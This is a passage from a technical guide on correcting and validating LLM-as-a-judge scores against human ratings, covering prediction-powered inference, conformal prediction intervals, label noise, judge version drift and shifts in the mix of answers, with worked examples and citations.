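| Constant offset, then the pass mark | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| Straight line, then the pass mark | 11.6 | 39.6 |
| Isotonic regression, then the pass mark | 10.7 | 39.6 |
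| Average of calibrated pass probabilities | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Pass rate of other labelled responses, without a judge | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Applying the pass mark to calibrated scores fails for the same reason as in the worked table, and the weak correlations make the problem worse. Calibrated scores that explain 8.5% of the variance have a standard deviation of about 0.57. They cluster around the workers' average of 6.97, just below the pass mark, so a small shift in the scores moves many responses across it.

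The last row shows that an accurate overall pass rate is no evidence that a judge is good. Lyu and Thompson got an accurate rate by ignoring the responses and reusing the pass rate from the other labelled tasks. A judge is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise than the labels alone would, or helps to distinguish between responses.

They tested precision by estimating the overall average and pass rate with worker ratings for only 5 to 50% of the tasks. PPI with isotonic regression gave intervals 2 to 12% wider than those from the worker ratings alone. PPI++ with the judges' raw scores did slightly better, with estimates whose standard deviation was 0.96 to 1.02 times that of estimates from the worker ratings alone. Estimates from ordinary PPI, which gives the judge full weight, were up to 1.8 times as variable.

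The formula predicts these results. An *r*² of 0.085 can reduce the standard error by at most 4.3%, so 100 labels with the correction give about as precise an estimate as 109 labels alone. Random errors in the workers' ratings also lower *r*², even when a judge assesses the responses well.

### How many labels to collect

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a Python package that applies PPI++ to averages and common statistical tests. Based on simulations with pass-or-fail, continuous and 1–5 ratings, Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system. The package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15.

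Thirty labels are enough for a trustworthy interval, but it may still be wide. In the worked example, PPI with 30 labels and 1,000 further judge ratings would give a 95% interval of ±0.26. Showing that one system is 0.1 points better than another would take roughly 600 labels for each, if their errors are independent.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 expert labels, because PPI and a similar method became unstable with fewer. The paper estimated regression coefficients, which are harder to estimate precisely than a single average, so the two recommendations don't necessarily conflict.

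Arawjo also advises evaluators to aim for an *r*² of at least 0.4. At that level in the simulations, using the judge was equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels. Below 0.2, the gain was as low as 6% in the worst case, and it is simpler to drop the judge and use the human ratings alone. These thresholds correspond to weighted kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43 in the simulations, but kappa can understate how useful a judge is for PPI. The judge in the worked table has an *r*² of 0.61, well above the target, but a kappa of only 0.48 because it is lenient, which PPI corrects.

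The labelled answers must be a random sample, because picking answers that look interesting or difficult would bias the correction. If two systems answer the same questions, people should rate both systems' answers to each sampled question. The evaluator should also finish adjusting the judge's prompt on other answers before using the labelled ones. Otherwise the judge will fit the labelled answers unusually well, and the correction will underestimate the judge's errors on the rest.

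Correction is still necessary when judge and human agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations with 1–5 ratings, false positives in tests on uncorrected scores were most likely when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because an accurate judge has little random error, so even a small bias in favour of one system looks statistically significant.

A bias can also hide a real difference. In one of Arawjo's examples, which uses invented data, a developer changes a program to give shorter, plainer feedback. People would rate the new feedback 1.5 points higher out of 25, but the judge favours long texts. Its ratings of 60 pairs put the new version 0.08 points lower (interval −1.15 to 0.98), even though its agreement with people is high (intraclass correlation 0.83). PPI with 15 labelled pairs puts the new version 1.43 points higher (interval 0.53 to 2.32), and the developer doesn't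 need to know about the length bias.

If the judge matches the human ratings on every labelled answer, the correction treats it as perfect, which is rash with only 30 labels. Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers for each system, one that the judge rates a step too high and one that it rates a step too low. This leaves the estimated bias at zero but adds some uncertainty.

### A limit on the savings

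*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that for pass-or-fail evaluations, a judge that is no more accurate than the system it evaluates can at best halve the number of labels needed. Suppose a share *b* of the system's answers are truly good, and the judge agrees with the true labels on a share *a* of the answers. If 0.5 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*, then *r*² is at most 0.5, and *n* labels combined with the judge give at most the precision of 2*n* labels alone.

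For example, suppose people pass 90 of a system's 100 answers, and the judge agrees with people on 90 of the 100. The most useful judge with this agreement rate fails all ten bad answers and ten good ones. Its *r*² is 0.44, so 100 human labels combined with the judge are worth at most 180 without it. If the judge instead misses five bad answers and fails five good ones, they are worth at most 125. A judge that passes everything also agrees with people on 90 answers, but adds no information.

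The theorem covers every unbiased method that chooses answers for human labeling uniformly at random and uses only those labels and the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities or other graded scores, but only for PPI and with the accuracy condition adapted to such scores. In both versions, the human labels are pass or fail.

In the worked example, 100 labels were worth about 220. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't apply to an average on a five-level scale. It doesn't apply to the worked pass rate either, because people pass only 42% of the answers while the judge agrees with them on 62%, so *a* is greater than *b*. The gains for the pass rate still stayed below a factor of two.

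Treating *a* and *b* as measures of the two models' abilities makes sense only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. That is true of multiple-choice questions, where the judge has to work out the answer itself. It may not be true when the judge has a reference answer or a detailed rubric, or when a task is hard to do but easy to check.

In tests on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the possible gain from pass-or-fail verdicts was below two, and often well below, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 points less accurate than the judge. In tests on MT-Bench that used GPT-4 in place of expert raters, the gain sometimes approached two but stayed below it.

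The limit rises as the judge improves relative to the system. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, a set of labels could be as useful as one up to four times as large. With a quarter as many mistakes, it could be as useful as one up to eight times as large. Sampling separately from different groups of answers can also help, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests it rarely raised the gain above a factor of two for the strongest systems. The method is therefore likely to save the fewest labels for new models that outperform the available judges.

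## Prediction intervals for a single rating

An evaluator deciding whether a person should check a particular answer needs a prediction interval, a range likely to contain the human rating of that answer. A confidence interval for the system's average rating is little help with a single answer. In the worked example, PPI estimated the average to within 0.15 points, but the human ratings of answers that the judge scored 4 ranged from 2 to 4.

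### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds such ranges from a predictor's past errors, without assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution or any other particular shape. The "split" version has four steps:

1. Fit a correction from judge scores to human ratings on one set of labelled answers, then leave it unchanged.
2. Apply it to a second set of *n* labelled answers and record the size of each error, |prediction − *h*|.
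3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the share of misses the evaluator will accept. Call this error *q*.
4. For a new answer, report the range from prediction − *q* to prediction + *q*.

This works because the error on a new answer is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 positions among the recorded errors. The chance that it is no larger than *q* is therefore at least 1 − *α*, however bad the judge is, although a worse judge makes *q* larger. A 90% interval (*α* = 0.10) needs at least nine answers in the second set, because with fewer the required position would be beyond the largest recorded error.

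As with PPI, the evaluator has to measure the errors on answers that were not used to fit the correction. *Beyond the Score* (2025), which applies the method to essay scores, splits its data into three parts: one to train the scorer, one to measure its uncertainty and one for testing.

The old and new answers must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition holds if both are randomly sampled from the same system's answers, but it may not hold if the new answers come from a different system.

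The guarantee holds only on average over answers. 90% intervals might contain the human rating for nearly all ordinary answers but for only half of the bad ones. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) points out that methods that assume nothing about the distribution can't generally guarantee 90% coverage for each case.

### An interval for the worked table

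Suppose an evaluator has already fixed the correction that turns judge scores of 3, 4 and 5 into 2, 3 and 4, and the 100 answers in the worked table were not used to choose it. The corrected score is right for 48 answers and off by one for 52. A 90% interval uses the 91st smallest error, because 101 × 0.90 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91. That error is 1, so the interval extends one level above and below the corrected score.

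Without the correction, the judge is exactly right on 31 answers, off by one on 48 and off by two on 21, so the 91st smallest error is 2.

| Judge's score | Interval around the corrected score | Interval around the raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 |
| 4 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 5 |
| 5 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |

The corrected intervals contain three of the five levels, and the raw ones contain 3.9 on average. An evaluator who ignored the judge would need four levels, because the shortest range that covers at least 90 of the human ratings is 2 to 5.

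The corrected intervals cover all 100 ratings. The errors here are whole numbers of levels, and increasing the margin from 0 to 1 raises coverage from 48% to 100%, so an evaluator who wanted only 60% coverage would get the same intervals.

An interval that covers three rating levels may still be too wide for a decision. If the pass mark is 4, the intervals for judge scores of 4 and 5 each include both passing and failing ratings, so the probability of passing at each judge score is more useful for deciding whether an item passes.

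### Intervals around raw scores

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) puts intervals around raw scores, as in the last column above. Four judges, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, rated 240 news summaries from SummEval. The 90% intervals contained on average about three levels for relevance, 3.0 to 4.5 for coherence, and 4.5 to 5.0, nearly the whole scale, for consistency and fluency. Coverage was between 93% and 100%, above the 90% target for the same reason as in the worked table.

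Gupta and Kumar suggest using the width of the interval to find summaries that are hard to judge. They report a correlation of 0.58 between interval width and the judge's error across all judges and qualities, but within single qualities the correlation was only −0.01 to 0.34. They also find that different judges tend to give wide intervals to the same summaries. But their method uses one margin for all summaries with the same judge and quality, so the width varies only because intervals are cut off at the ends of the scale. With a margin of 2, a score of 3 gets an interval of five levels and a score of 5 gets three. Judges that agree on the scores will therefore tend to agree on the widths, whether or not a summary is hard to judge.

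### Nine methods and an adjustment to the ends

More elaborate methods can give wider intervals to answers whose ratings are less certain. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares nine methods, all based on the judge's probabilities for the five ratings. Seven treat the rating as a continuous number. One, conformalized quantile regression, predicts a low and a high value for each answer and moves both by a margin measured on labelled answers. Another, R2CCP, estimates how likely each point on the scale is and keeps the points whose likelihood is above a threshold. The other two methods, designed for ordinal data, start from the judge's most probable rating and add neighbouring ratings until the total probability is high enough.

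The continuous methods produce intervals such as 2.2 to 3.9, whose ends are not ratings anyone can give. Sheng and colleagues therefore move each end to the nearest possible rating, which here gives 2 to 4. This can't reduce coverage, because moving an end inward removes only values no one could have given, and moving it outward can only add a rating.

Each summary's human rating in this study is the average of three people's scores, so possible ratings are a third of a point apart. The adjustment therefore changes an interval of 4.6–4.9 to 4.67–5. When GPT-4o mini rated relevance, the adjustment raised R2CCP's coverage from 89.7% to 93.4%, while the average interval width stayed at 1.97.

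The table shows R2CCP's results after the adjustment, averaged over 30 random splits of the data. Width is the distance between an interval's two ends, so the maximum is 4. With whole-number ratings, an interval of width 2 includes three levels. The target coverage was 90%.

| Ratings | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries: consistency | 0.68 (92%) | 0.68 (92%) | 0.59 (92%) |
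| News summaries: coherence | 2.62 (93%) | 2.30 (93%) | 2.43 (93%) |
| News summaries: fluency | 0.91 (91%) | 0.89 (92%) | 0.95 (92%) |
| News summaries: relevance | 1.97 (93%) | 1.99 (93%) | 1.98 (94%) |
| Dialogue summaries: consistency | 1.84 (93%) | 1.85 (93%) | 1.73 (94%) |
| Dialogue summaries: coherence | 1.63 (93%) | 1.31 (94%) | 1.41 (94%) |
| Dialogue summaries: fluency | 1.15 (93%) | 1.19 (94%) | 1.15 (94%) |
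| Dialogue summaries: relevance | 1.72 (94%) | 1.70 (93%) | 1.60 (93%) |
| Reasoning: CosmosQA | 2.93 (89%) | 2.91 (91%) | 2.88 (89%) |
| Reasoning: DROP | 2.41 (89%) | 2.25 (90%) | 2.34 (90%) |
| Reasoning: e-SNLI | 1.71 (90%) | 1.80 (92%) | 1.55 (90%) |
| Reasoning: GSM8K | 2.09 (87%) | 1.82 (87%) | 1.96 (89%) |

The width of the intervals depended much more on the kind of rating than on the judge. Sheng and colleagues take the narrow intervals for fluency as a sign that the judges are confident, but GPT-4o mini's raw fluency scores were off by almost two points on average. That is why Gupta and Kumar, who used the same judge and collection, got intervals of 4.99 levels. R2CCP's intervals are narrow because it first learns from human ratings, and nearly all of these summaries are fluent. An interval can therefore be narrow because human ratings hardly vary, even if the judge can't tell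 good answers from bad ones.

Before the adjustment, coverage on the reasoning tasks was often too low. One method covered only 56% of the ratings in e-SNLI. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning collections, with about 200 rated answers each, were too small. But split conformal prediction guarantees average coverage even for small samples, although the intervals are less stable. The paper describes only one split, with half the answers for calibration and half for testing, so coverage may instead have been low because some methods used the same answers for fitting and for measuring errors.

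The researchers also tested R2CCP on data that were not exchangeable, calibrating it on news summaries and then using it on dialogue summaries. Coverage for consistency ratings fell to between 18% and 24%, and adjusting the intervals' endpoints raised it only to about 31%.

### The midpoint as a score

The midpoint of an interval can also serve as a corrected score. The table compares the average absolute errors of three ways to get a single number from GPT-4o mini.

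| Ratings | Written score | Mean of the score distribution | Midpoint of R2CCP interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries: consistency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.43 |
| News summaries: coherence | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| News summaries: fluency | 1.98 | 1.73 | 0.49 |
| News summaries: relevance | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning: e-SNLI | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| Reasoning: CosmosQA | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.22 |
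| Reasoning: GSM8K | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.28 |

Sheng and colleagues conclude that midpoints are consistently less biased than the alternatives. Their results support this for both kinds of summaries, but midpoints were worse on some of the reasoning tasks.

The comparison also gives the midpoint an advantage, because R2CCP was trained on human ratings and the other two scores did not use them. For fluency, the midpoint's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.33 and that of the score distribution's mean was 0.32, so nearly all of the improvement came from correcting the level of the scores rather than their order. A straight line or isotonic regression might have done as well. In the basic method with one margin, the midpoint is the corrected score itself, so computing the interval does not improve it.

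The researchers also tried showing the judge its interval and asking for a new rating. In their examples, a judge whose first score was outside the interval often kept that score. It changed the score more often when it could give a fractional one, but then usually moved only to the nearest end of the interval.

### Judges that see images

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Three judges rated 5,717 answers to questions about images, drawn from 14 collections. Each answer had one human rating, from 1 to 5. The last row of the table, calculated from the published counts of human ratings, shows what an evaluator could achieve without a judge.

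| Judge | Pearson correlation | Width before adjustment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 0.40 | 3.05 | 90.0% |
| Phi-4 15B | 0.30 | 3.13 | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 2.85 | 89.8% |
| No judge, always "2 to 5" | – | 3.00 | 88.8% |

By this comparison, the judges narrowed the range very little. Moving the ends of their intervals inward to whole ratings would have shortened the intervals without reducing coverage. The paper's formula moves the ends inward, but the reported widths grew to between 3.41 and 3.70 and coverage rose to 98%, so the program must have moved many ends outward. After that adjustment, 69% of LLaVA-Critic's intervals covered the entire scale.

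Coverage also differed greatly between good and bad answers, which the average does not show. Before the adjustment, LLaVA-Critic's intervals contained the human rating for 99.7% of the answers that people had rated 3, but for only 53% of those rated 1, which the judge usually scored much too high. An evaluator looking for the worst answers could not rely on the 90% figure.

The paper's title refers to datasets where the judge's ranking was informative but its intervals were wide. On ChartQA, which has questions about charts, LLaVA-Critic had its highest correlation, 0.51, and an interval width of 3.08. On WIT, the correlation was only 0.16, but the intervals were narrower, at 2.38. Kumar and colleagues treat this mismatch as a distinct failure that standard measures miss. A simpler explanation is that correlation depends on the spread of the human ratings, while width is measured in points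 on the scale. If people's ratings of the chart answers varied more, the judge could predict a larger share of that variation and still make larger errors. A correlation of 0.51 is also too low to show that a judge ranks answers well.

### What makes intervals wide

If the errors are roughly normal, a 90% interval around the best straight-line prediction has a width of about

3.29 · SD(*h*) · √(1 − *r*²),

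where SD(*h*) is the standard deviation of the human ratings and *r* is the judge's correlation with them. The table uses the standard deviation from the worked table, 1.11.

| Correlation | Approximate width |
|---|---|
| 0 (no judge) | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.78 (worked table) | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 |

A weak judge therefore gives wide intervals even after a perfect correction for severity. On Polaris, a collection of image captions, LLaVA-Critic had a correlation of 0.91 and an interval width of 0.68. Phi-4, which is twice as large, had a correlation of 0.13 and a width of 3.60, though Kumar and colleagues tested it on only part of the collection. They attribute LLaVA-Critic's narrow intervals mainly to the clear task and to labels that average several people's ratings, but Phi-4's result shows that the judge matters too.

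Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. When Kumar and colleagues gave R2CCP the probabilities from all three judges, the intervals were 3.14 wide on the 14 collections, compared with 2.85 for Gemini alone. In *Robust Conformal Consensus*, Liu (2026) combines intervals from the three judges that Sheng and colleagues used and concludes that the combined intervals are more reliable. However, their widths and coverages are almost exactly the averages of the judges' separate results. Some coverages are as low as 71%, although Liu proves that the combined intervals should reach 90%.

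Mixing easy and hard tasks also widens intervals, because a margin large enough for the hard tasks is too large for the easy ones. Kumar and colleagues sorted the 14 collections into three groups by difficulty and calibrated each group separately, which requires enough labels in each group. The average width after adjustment fell from 3.55 to 2.96 for the easy group and rose from 3.63 to 3.78 for the hard group, where coverage improved from 96.7% to 98.2%.

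Disagreement among people limits how narrow any judge's prediction intervals can be. If human ratings have a reliability of 0.7, even a judge that scored every answer at its true quality would need an interval about 2.0 wide in the worked example. Sheng and colleagues measured something similar by using one randomly chosen rater to predict the average of all three. For the coherence of news summaries, this required a width of 2.0, compared with 2.2 to 2.7 for the model judges. For the coherence of dialogue summaries, the rater also needed 2.0, but the judges needed only 1.3 to 1.7. R2CCP was trained on human ratings to correct the judges' scores, while the rater's scores were not corrected, so the narrower intervals don't show that the judges understood the dialogues better.

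## Noisy human labels, new model versions and new tasks

A correction is based on how one version of a judge compared with particular raters on particular answers. It reproduces any mistakes those raters shared, and it can become inaccurate when the model, the task or the mix of answers changes.

### How noisy ratings limit correlation

Suppose each human rating is the answer's true quality plus a random error, *h* = *q* + *e*, and a perfect judge scores every answer at exactly *q*. The error is unrelated to *q*, so the judge's correlation with the human ratings is

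cov(*q*, *h*) / (SD(*q*) · SD(*h*)) = SD(*q*) / SD(*h*) = √reliability.

With a reliability of 0.5, even this judge reaches only about 0.71. Averaging several people's ratings of each answer raises the ceiling.

| People rating each answer | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The correlation between two people's ratings of the same answers estimates the reliability of a single rating. For the trained raters of Sunkavalli's English essays, it was between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the set. On Set 8, the best judge had a correlation of 0.69 with one rater, higher than the other rater's 0.62. The judge still fell short of the √0.62 ≈ 0.79 that scores without any error could have reached.

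Comparing two raters also shows how many wrong verdicts noise alone can explain. On Set 1, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, one trained rater failed 4% of the essays while the other passed them. The figure for the uncorrected judges ranged from 11% to 86%.

Group averages can be even less reliable than single ratings. Lyu and Thompson compared averages from two halves of the workers' ratings and estimated that the average rating of each occupation had a reliability of only 0.093. By the formula above, a perfect judge's correlation with those averages would be about 0.30, so a low correlation with them is little evidence against a judge.

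Noise also limits how many labels a judge can save in PPI. Since *r*² can't exceed the reliability of the ratings, 100 single ratings with a reliability of 0.5 can give at most the precision of 200, however good the judge is.

### What noise does to a correction

Random errors in the human ratings make an offset, a straight line or isotonic regression less precise but don't bias them, because all three depend on averages of the ratings. With a fixed number of ratings, it is usually better to rate more answers than to rate each answer several times. If the reliability is 0.5, the average from 300 answers rated once has half the variance of the average from 100 answers rated three times each. The evaluator needs second ratings only for a random subset of answers, to estimate the reliability.

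Noise can change pass rates systematically even when it leaves the average unchanged. Suppose 100 answers all deserve a 3, and each rater gives a 2 a quarter of the time, a 3 half the time and a 4 a quarter of the time. The average is still 3, but with one rater per answer and a pass mark of 4, about 25 answers pass. If three people rate each answer and the evaluator takes the median, about 16 pass. A correction fitted to single ratings therefore predicts a different pass rate from one fitted to medians, so the evaluator has to decide whether the judge is meant to replace a single rater or the median of three.

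Errors that the raters share don't average out. If the people who rated the anchor set gave scores that were too high, a corrected judge's scores will be too high by the same amount, and more ratings from the same people won't reveal the error.

### When disagreement among people hides a judge's errors

Noisy labels can also make a judge look as good as a person. Elangovan and colleagues sorted the 1,600 SummEval summaries by how well the three expert raters agreed. The table shows the results for coherence, with Mistral Large 2 as the judge. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, corrected for chance, and like weighted kappa it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

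| Summaries | Alpha among the experts | Alpha, judge and median expert | Spearman correlation, judge and median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| All three experts agreed (12%) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| All three experts differed (21%) | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Across all summaries, the judge agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with one another, but where the experts were unanimous, it fell far short of their agreement with one another. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that judges seem to match the typical human rating largely because the labels are noisy.

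The comparison with the experts exaggerates this, because their figures of 1.00 and 0.19 result from how the researchers sorted the summaries. The judge's alpha was lowest on the unanimous summaries, but its rank correlation was highest there, which suggests that it ordered these summaries well but scored them at the wrong level. People agree most often at the ends of the scale, and this judge gave no 1s and hardly any 5s, although the median expert gave a 5 to more than 24% of the summaries. A correction fitted to human ratings might therefore remove much of the problem.

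Other errors on unanimous items are harder to correct. In one collection of questions about whether a sentence follows from a text, all five raters agreed on 58% of the items. Claude 3 Sonnet disagreed with them on 11% of those items, and label noise is unlikely to explain these disagreements. Over the whole collection, the model's alpha with the majority label was 0.72, slightly above the raters' alpha of 0.70 with one another.

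If two people give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on an item, a coin flip always agrees with one of them. In a simulation, Elangovan and colleagues found that when people disagreed on enough items, random labels could seem to match people better than people matched one another. They recommend reporting agreement separately for contested and uncontested items.

However, two people may read a summary equally carefully and still disagree about how coherent it is. Having the same person rate the summary again helps to separate such differences in standards from careless mistakes, because a mistake is unlikely to recur, while a difference in standards should persist. An anchor set with one rating per answer can't distinguish them. The reliability formula treats both as noise, so a model that learns individual raters' standards, as LLM-Rubric does, could in principle exceed the ceiling.

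For questions of perception, Elangovan and colleagues also compare distributions of ratings. They group the answers by median human rating and measure how far the distribution of the judge's ratings is from the distribution of human ratings in each group. This method doesn't require a single correct rating, but it can miss individual answers that the judge gets badly wrong.

### Ratings with more than one defensible answer

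A single person may also find several ratings defensible, because the answer lacks context or the rubric is vague. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the rating form allows them to choose only one.

If half the raters mark a comment as toxic, they may be split between those who are sure that it is toxic and those who are sure that it isn't, or they may all find both verdicts reasonable and choose at random. A moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic should treat these two cases differently. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish them unless the form has a separate option, such as "maybe", for raters who find both verdicts reasonable.

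When more than one rating is reasonable, models and people may choose between them differently, which affects the choice of judge. The researchers asked models both for a single rating and for every rating that could reasonably apply. When a model chose the negative rating for a summary's fluency, it also accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. Two raters who agree on which ratings are reasonable can therefore give different ratings.

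Guerdan and colleagues chose judges by their agreement with people's single ratings, then tested them on deciding which outputs to filter out and estimating how common a property is. Across 11 tasks and nine models, these judges performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing sets of reasonable ratings.

That figure depends on an assumption about the human raters. The datasets contained only single ratings, so the researchers simulated the sets of ratings that people would have accepted. The best measure based on single ratings was the KL divergence between the human and judge distributions. It did nearly as well when the researchers assumed that few people who chose the negative rating would also accept the positive one, and substantially worse only when the assumed share was above about 20 to 30%.

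Adding a "maybe" option works for yes-or-no questions but not for a scale from 1 to 5, which has 31 possible sets of acceptable ratings. An evaluator can instead ask people to tick every level that fits. In the simulations, it worked almost as well to collect both single ratings and tick-all-that-fit ratings for only 100 items, and use them to estimate how people choose when more than one level fits. A cheaper option is to give the human raters and the model judge the same rule, such as "if two levels fit, choose the lower".

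### New versions of the judge

A change of model can invalidate a correction even if the human ratings are perfect. Sunkavalli's essay audit included five pairs of older and newer models. The table shows how the average score changed on the Portuguese essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000, along with two measures of agreement with the human scores.

| Older and newer model | Change in average score | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
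|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five changes in the average were too large to be due to chance, and they had no consistent direction. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. The correlation never fell, so an evaluator who tracked only the correlation would have considered every update harmless or an improvement.

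If a school scored one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and equally good essays the next year with 4.6, the second Sonnet update would lower the average by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. A correction fitted to the older version would not remove any of this drop. When Sunkavalli fitted a separate offset to each version with 100 human-scored essays, the expected difference was −0.1 points. A single recalibration would usually be within 13 points of the truth.

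These comparisons can't show whether the model itself caused the changes. Sunkavalli used all the models through one online service, so the software that runs them may also have changed. Either change requires a new correction, so the cause matters little to the evaluator. However, a judge's scores could shift without a new version name.

### Rescoring a fixed set

An evaluator can detect such shifts by scoring a fixed set of answers before and after an update, then testing whether the average change in an answer's score is zero. Using the same answers removes variation in their quality from the comparison, and the test doesn't require human ratings.

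With 20 essays, each scored three times by both versions, Sunkavalli's test detected four of the five shifts with a probability of at least 86%. It raised a false alarm in 4 to 6% of cases. Detecting the fifth shift, −19 points between the Opus versions, required about 100 essays.

The differences between two versions' scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions. Even at 47, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 47 / √20 = 10.5 points, so a shift of 19 points is less than two standard errors. With 100 essays, the standard error is 4.7 points, and the same shift is about four standard errors. The size of the fixed set should therefore depend on the smallest shift that would change a decision.

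Tracking weighted kappa also works but is less efficient, detecting the large Sonnet shift 77% of the time with 20 essays. It also requires human scores and doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or more lenient. The test on average scores can miss a new version that scores weak answers higher and strong ones lower, because the average may not change. Comparing the spread and the pass rate as well would catch many of these cases.

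The evaluator should save the old version's scores while that version is still available. During the audit, the provider withdrew Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4 before the model had scored the English essays. If the fixed set also has human ratings, the evaluator can refit the correction as soon as the test detects a shift.

### New tasks

Corrections also transfer poorly between tasks. Across judges, the change in severity between the Portuguese and English essays ranged from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. The language, rubric, scale, students and graders all changed at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered most.

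A new essay topic alone had much less effect. The Portuguese essays cover eight topics, all scored with the same rubric. Each judge's severity varied between topics with a standard deviation of about 16 points, compared with 64 points between judges. A correction fitted to some of these topics would probably work reasonably well on another.

### A new mix of answers

A correction can fail when the mix of answers changes, even if the judge, the raters and the rubric stay the same. Suppose a new batch matches the worked table except that it has twice as many answers with a human rating of 2. The judge's error rates stay fixed, so it still rates 8 of every 18 such answers a 3 and the other 10 a 4.

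There are now 60 answers with a judge score of 4. People rate 20 of them a 2, 25 a 3 and 15 a 4, for an average of 2.92. The average used to be 3.10, so a correction that turns a 4 into 3.10 is now too generous. The reason is Bayes' rule,

P(*h* | *j*) ∝ P(*j* | *h*) · P(*h*).

The judge's behaviour, P(*j* | *h*), hasn't changed, but the distribution of human ratings at each judge score also depends on how common each human rating is.

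The table applies corrections fitted to the original 100 answers to the new batch of 118.

| Correction fitted to the old mix | Estimate for the new mix | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Average: none | 4.02 | 3.02 |
| Average: offset, or ordinary PPI with the old labels | 3.12 | 3.02 |
| Average: straight line or isotonic regression | 3.10 | 3.02 |
| Average: quantile matching with middle ranks | 3.02 | 3.02 |
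| Pass rate: probability of passing at each score | 38.1% | 35.6% |
| Pass rate: Rogan–Gladen | 31.2% | 35.6% |

Quantile matching is right only because two errors happen to cancel; it was 0.10 too low on the old mix. It fails in a worse way if the evaluator ranks the judge's scores within each new batch but keeps the old human distribution, because every batch will then seem about as good as the first.

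Proportional-odds regression and tables of P(*h* | *j*) fail for the same reason as isotonic regression. A full table of P(*j* | *h*) would still be correct, but this judge uses too few distinct scores for an evaluator to apply it. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a wrong estimate because the extra 2s raise the judge's specificity from 0.345 to 0.368.

Even an error of 0.08 in the average distorts comparisons. The human average fell by 0.18, from 3.20 to 3.02, while the isotonic estimate fell by only 0.10, understating the decline by almost half.

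The change in human ratings is also hard to detect from the judge's scores. The share of human 2s rises from 18% to 31%, but the judge's shares of 3s, 4s and 5s change only from 20%, 50% and 30% to 24%, 51% and 25%. The reliable remedy is to have people rate a random sample of the new answers. An evaluator who knows how the mix of human ratings has changed can instead weight the old labels to match it, which here means counting every old label of 2 twice.

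Isotonic regression remains accurate under another kind of change, where a new batch has more answers that the judge scores 3 but people still give the same average rating at each judge score. If the judge gives 40% of the answers a 3, 40% a 4 and 20% a 5, isotonic regression correctly estimates an average human rating of 2.82, while the offset gives 2.90. The judge's scores alone can't show which kind of change has occurred.

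### Errors that differ between groups

A correction can also be right on average but wrong for an identifiable group. Suppose half of the 50 answers that the judge scored 4 are long, and people give the long ones an average of 3.5 and the short ones 2.7. The overall average is still 3.1, so the usual correction underrates the long answers by 0.4 and overrates the short ones by the same amount. A system that writes mostly long answers will seem worse than it is. The same kind of error can affect one model's answers, or occur when rubrics differ from item to item, as in BiGGen Bench.

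An evaluator can check for this by averaging the remaining errors in each group of anchors. In the worked table, the errors after isotonic regression have a standard deviation of about 0.69. The average for a group of 25 anchors therefore has a standard error of about 0.14, which is small enough to detect an average error of 0.4 but not one of 0.1.

Fitting a separate correction for each group is simple when there are only two or three groups. But two lengths, four model families and five judge scores already make 40 combinations, many of which will have hardly any anchors. Correcting the lengths and the families one after the other can fail too, because the second correction may undo part of the first.

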